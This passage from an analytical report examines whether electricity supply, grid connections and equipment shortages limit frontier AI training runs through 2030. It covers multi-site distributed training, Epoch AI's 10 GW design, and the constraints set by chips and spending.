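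Equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres. The evidence on gas turbines is weaker. Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, an unsigned report, states that the largest turbines are sold out until about 2029 or 2030.

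Public opposition could add to the delays. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former US congressman points out that developers are asking Americans to pay for a modernised grid, or accept a nuclear plant nearby, for a technology that most of them distrust and that may take their jobs. Moratoria on new data centres have already led to lawsuits.

Several think tanks have concluded that electricity is the main constraint on American AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity limits computing capacity more than chips or data do. The Institute for Progress estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need another 130 GW by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. Even if only half the new demand were American, it would be more than twice the new supply. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported that a technology analyst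 visiting China found that AI companies there took their electricity for granted.

### A prediction from before GPT-5

A forum post written before GPT-5's release used the same reasoning to argue that growth in the number of chips per run could slow sharply after that model, which its author gave a 33 percent chance. GPT-4 had needed 15 to 25 MW, so a GPT-5 with ten times as many chips would need around 250 MW. Another tenfold increase would need 1 to 2.5 GW, and no data centre that large existed. If building one took four years, the number of chips could grow by only 1.8x a year.

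Gigawatt sites arrived sooner than that. By late November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each had more than 1 GW of IT power. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, for reasons mostly unrelated to electricity.

The argument was therefore wrong about sites. It is harder to tell whether it was also wrong about runs, because no developer has published a chip count for a run in 2026. The argument's author did identify one of its main weaknesses, that developers might split a run between several data centres.

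### Faster construction and private power plants

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. It counted from the first land clearing shown in satellite images or permits to the point when the whole facility can draw 1 GW. The full project takes longer, because developers first have to find land and arrange power. Epoch AI also says that some of its dates came from plans.

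Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre planned with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, and described such power as a stopgap. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI is about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power. More than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each will supply at least 2.1 GW. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the campus would need 1.7 to 2.0 GW, which leaves some spare capacity to cover for engines under repair. These are piston engines, so a shortage of large turbines need not delay them.

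*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the grid can't add capacity fast enough for the largest developers, but projects that data centres will keep growing, with on-site power supplying more than half of new ones each year by 2028.

Some of the larger plans may never be built. Latitude Media describes several campuses in the western United States that would start with gas turbines and eventually exceed 10 GW. Fermi, a company planning a large gas-powered campus in Texas, lost 34 percent of its share value in a day when a prospective tenant withdrew $150 million of funding.

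For most of the year, the existing grid also has room for more data centres, because utilities build it for the few hours of highest demand. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University report found that American grids could take roughly 100 GW of new data centres in the near term without new power plants or lines. Epoch AI cites 76 GW for data centres that agree to cut their power use for 22 hours a year, which would delay a training run very little. But this spare capacity is scattered across the country, so it would help a run spread over many sites more than one on a single 5 GW campus.

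### What developers can afford to pay

Cottier and colleagues found in a 2024 study that energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the price of energy tripled, the total cost would rise by only 4 to 12 percent.

Leaving the New Carlisle data centre idle for a month while it waits for power would cost about as much as doubling its electricity price for a year. The 1.1 GW site cost about $35 billion, or roughly $580 million a month if it lasts five years. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and 70 percent of capacity, its electricity would cost about $590 million a year.

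Developers could also afford to build power plants. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, put the cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. An H100 cost $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts. Building and running the plant capacity to supply it would add at most $6,000, or 20 percent.

Epoch AI expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030 because it thought a dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power by then. But in its more recent figures, computation per watt has improved by about 40 percent a year and computation per dollar by about 30 percent, so a dollar's worth of chips would need slightly less power each year.

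Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post that cites the essay, agrees that companies will pay a premium for reliable electricity, but argues that the United States can close the gap with China only by building energy infrastructure with the same urgency.

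The more serious objection is that the power may not be available in time. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) concludes that the grid can support the growth of data centres, but that plants, transmission lines and substations often take many years to build, while data centres take only a few. Spending more can shorten some of these delays, for example by buying engines when turbines are sold out. It helps much less with transmission lines, which Epoch AI says typically take about ten years and often meet political resistance.

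### How several sites train one model

A developer who can't get enough power in one place can divide the run. The usual method puts a full copy of the model at each site, and every update then has four steps:

1. Each site takes a share of the batch, which is the data for one update, in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. Its chips work out a correction for every weight in the model.
3. The sites pass these corrections around a ring of fibre-optic cable and add them together until every site has the total.
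4. Every site applies the same total, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

The sites don't need to exchange training data, only corrections, and the amount depends on the size of the model. Two things determine how long the exchange takes:

exchange time ≈ (number of weights × bits per correction) ÷ bandwidth + length of the ring × 5 microseconds per km

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry per second, and a developer can increase it by laying more fibre. The delay in the second term comes from the speed of light in glass, so spending more barely reduces it. In one second, an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the corrections for a model with only about 560 million weights, while frontier models have trillions.

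Larger batches reduce the number of exchanges, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, adding more data to a batch improves each update only slightly.

Google has the most experience with splitting a training run across data centres. It trained Gemini 1.5 on several groups of 4,096 TPUs in multiple data centres, and Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, later said these were in more than one metropolitan area. Google has not said how far apart they were, though EPRI cites a report of Google clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. For Gemini 2.5, Google divided each batch between nearby data centre buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 MW, most likely about 40. Google has therefore shown that the method works, but at a small fraction of the power forecast for 2030.

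Nvidia has tested a longer distance. In May 2025 it trained a model with 340 billion weights at two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### A design for a 10 GW run

Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would need with 2025 hardware. Its design places data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare.

| Part of the design | Value |
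|---|---|
| Chips | 3.7 million GB200 GPUs in 51,000 racks |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times Grok 4 |
| Model | 72 trillion weights |
| Fibre ring | 4,800 km, carrying 6 petabits per second each way |
| Time to process a batch | 4.8 seconds |
| Time to exchange corrections | 0.22 seconds |
| Cost of the network | $410 million |
| Cost of the buildings | $90 billion |
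| Cost of the racks | $150 billion |

With 16 bits per correction, the sites must send about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits) around the ring after each batch. This takes 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits per second, plus 0.024 seconds for the signals to travel the distance. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5 percent longer, or at most five days. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs.

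The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per batch, extrapolating from research on smaller models, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. A batch of 63 million tokens would take 0.27 seconds to process, so a 0.22-second exchange after each one would make the run about 80 percent longer. The developer could recover much of this time by adding bandwidth, or by sending the first corrections while the chips calculate the rest. Reinforcement learning would also be easier to distribute than the pure pretraining run that Epoch AI chose as a hard case.

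The power supply may be a bigger problem than the network. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of what it could in a year because it runs mainly when demand on the local grid peaks. A data centre next to it would need power all year, including the days when the grid needs the plant. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available and uses them to indicate how much power might be found nearby. A distributed run can continue if one site has to shut down for a few hours, because the other sites can take over its share of each batch. The run loses about 4 percent of its computing capacity while the site is off.

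Distributing a run across several sites would also make negotiations with utilities easier. A utility that builds lines for a 5 GW customer takes a large loss if that customer goes bankrupt, whereas a smaller customer would be easier to replace. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. But a network of sites has more points of failure, needs permits in several states, and rules out training methods that require more communication than the links can carry.

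Epoch AI concludes that developers will get as much power as they can at single sites before they distribute a run over long distances. For runs above 10 GW, it expects them to prefer a network of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The two approaches may overlap, however. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft, Google and others are already building gigawatt-scale data centres with links between them.

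### One run's share of all AI power

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI reached this figure by multiplying the number of chips sold since 2022 by their rated power, and by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. Actual use was lower, because the figure is for every chip running at full load, including some that had not yet been installed.

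EPRI had assumed only 10 GW for 2025. Part of the difference is timing, since EPRI used estimates for the start of the year or earlier. At the 60 to 70 percent annual growth EPRI considers most plausible, 10 GW would have become 16 or 17 GW by December. The rest of the difference probably comes from faster growth, higher overheads and the inclusion of more chip makers.

The central forecast for the start of 2030 is a run of 9 GW. That would use about 4 percent of the 200 to 250 GW that the newer starting point implies, or 9 percent of EPRI's original 100 GW. But no developer can use all of that power, and the largest sites have only a small part of it. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI, 13 large American data centres together had about 15 percent of the computing capacity delivered worldwide.

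### The limits estimated in 2024, and what has changed

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a training run on a single campus in the United States could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It based this range on company plans and on the view of the chief executive of NextEra, a utility, that 1 GW sites existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Colossus 2 has already passed the low end of the range.

For a network of sites, Epoch AI started from 40 GW of American data centre capacity and assumed growth of 15 percent a year, to 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It then assumed that the leading company would have 33 percent of this and could put 80 percent of its share into one run:

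30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The range was 2 to 45 GW with the uncertainties included. The central estimate was enough to supply the 6 GW that Epoch AI then expected the largest run to need.

AI capacity has grown much faster than the study assumed. If half the world's capacity is American, as EPRI estimates, the United States had about 15 GW at the end of 2025, already half of what the study projected for 2030. However, the study seems to have overestimated the share one company would have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI computing at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.

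EPRI's 2026 scenarios, which are based on projects planned or under construction, allow a rough update. They put American data centre consumption in 2030 at 380 to 790 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 GWh). Uses other than AI took about 150 terawatt-hours in 2024. If they stay at that level, 230 to 640 terawatt-hours will be left for AI, which corresponds to 38 to 104 GW of capacity if data centres draw 70 percent of their capacity on average. A developer with 15 percent of that capacity could run a network of 6 to 16 GW. If it used half for serving users and the rest for one training run, the run could have about 3 to 8 GW.

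That would cover the lower part of the 4 to 16 GW forecast but not the top. The estimate could be too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their shares. It could also be too high, because a developer that put all its research capacity into one run would have none left for experiments.

### Chips and money

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second. It estimated that power would allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and that chip supply would allow 9 × 10^29. The estimate for chips ranged from 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, so chips might limit runs first instead. The main obstacles to making more chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory.

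Epoch AI assumed that these limits would let production of AI chips grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Actual growth seems to have been within that range. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If each chip becomes 1.6x as powerful every year, the number sold has grown by a little over 50 percent a year.

The supply of working GPUs is still tight. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The higher price doesn't show whether the shortage is of chips or of powered buildings to put them in. The 10 GW design would need about 9.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of all those sold by the end of 2025. With newer chips, it would need fewer GPUs, but one developer would still have to outbid its rivals for them.

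The chips and buildings in that design would cost $240 billion, about a quarter of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. New gas plants for 10 GW would cost about $9 billion at Epoch AI's price, or 4 percent of that. A developer that could pay for the chips could therefore also pay for the power plants, though it would have to order them early enough.

The leading developers can grow faster than the industry only until they hold most of its computing. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the industry's computing and grow a third faster than the industry have about 80 percent after five years. Once they hold nearly all of it, quadrupling their computing each year would require the industry's spending to more than double annually. That spending already equals about 3 percent of US economic output and takes up most of the operating profits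 of the largest cloud companies.

For a run of several gigawatts at one site, the first obstacle is likely to be the grid connection or on-site power plant. A developer that can link many sites is more likely to run out of money for chips before it runs out of power.
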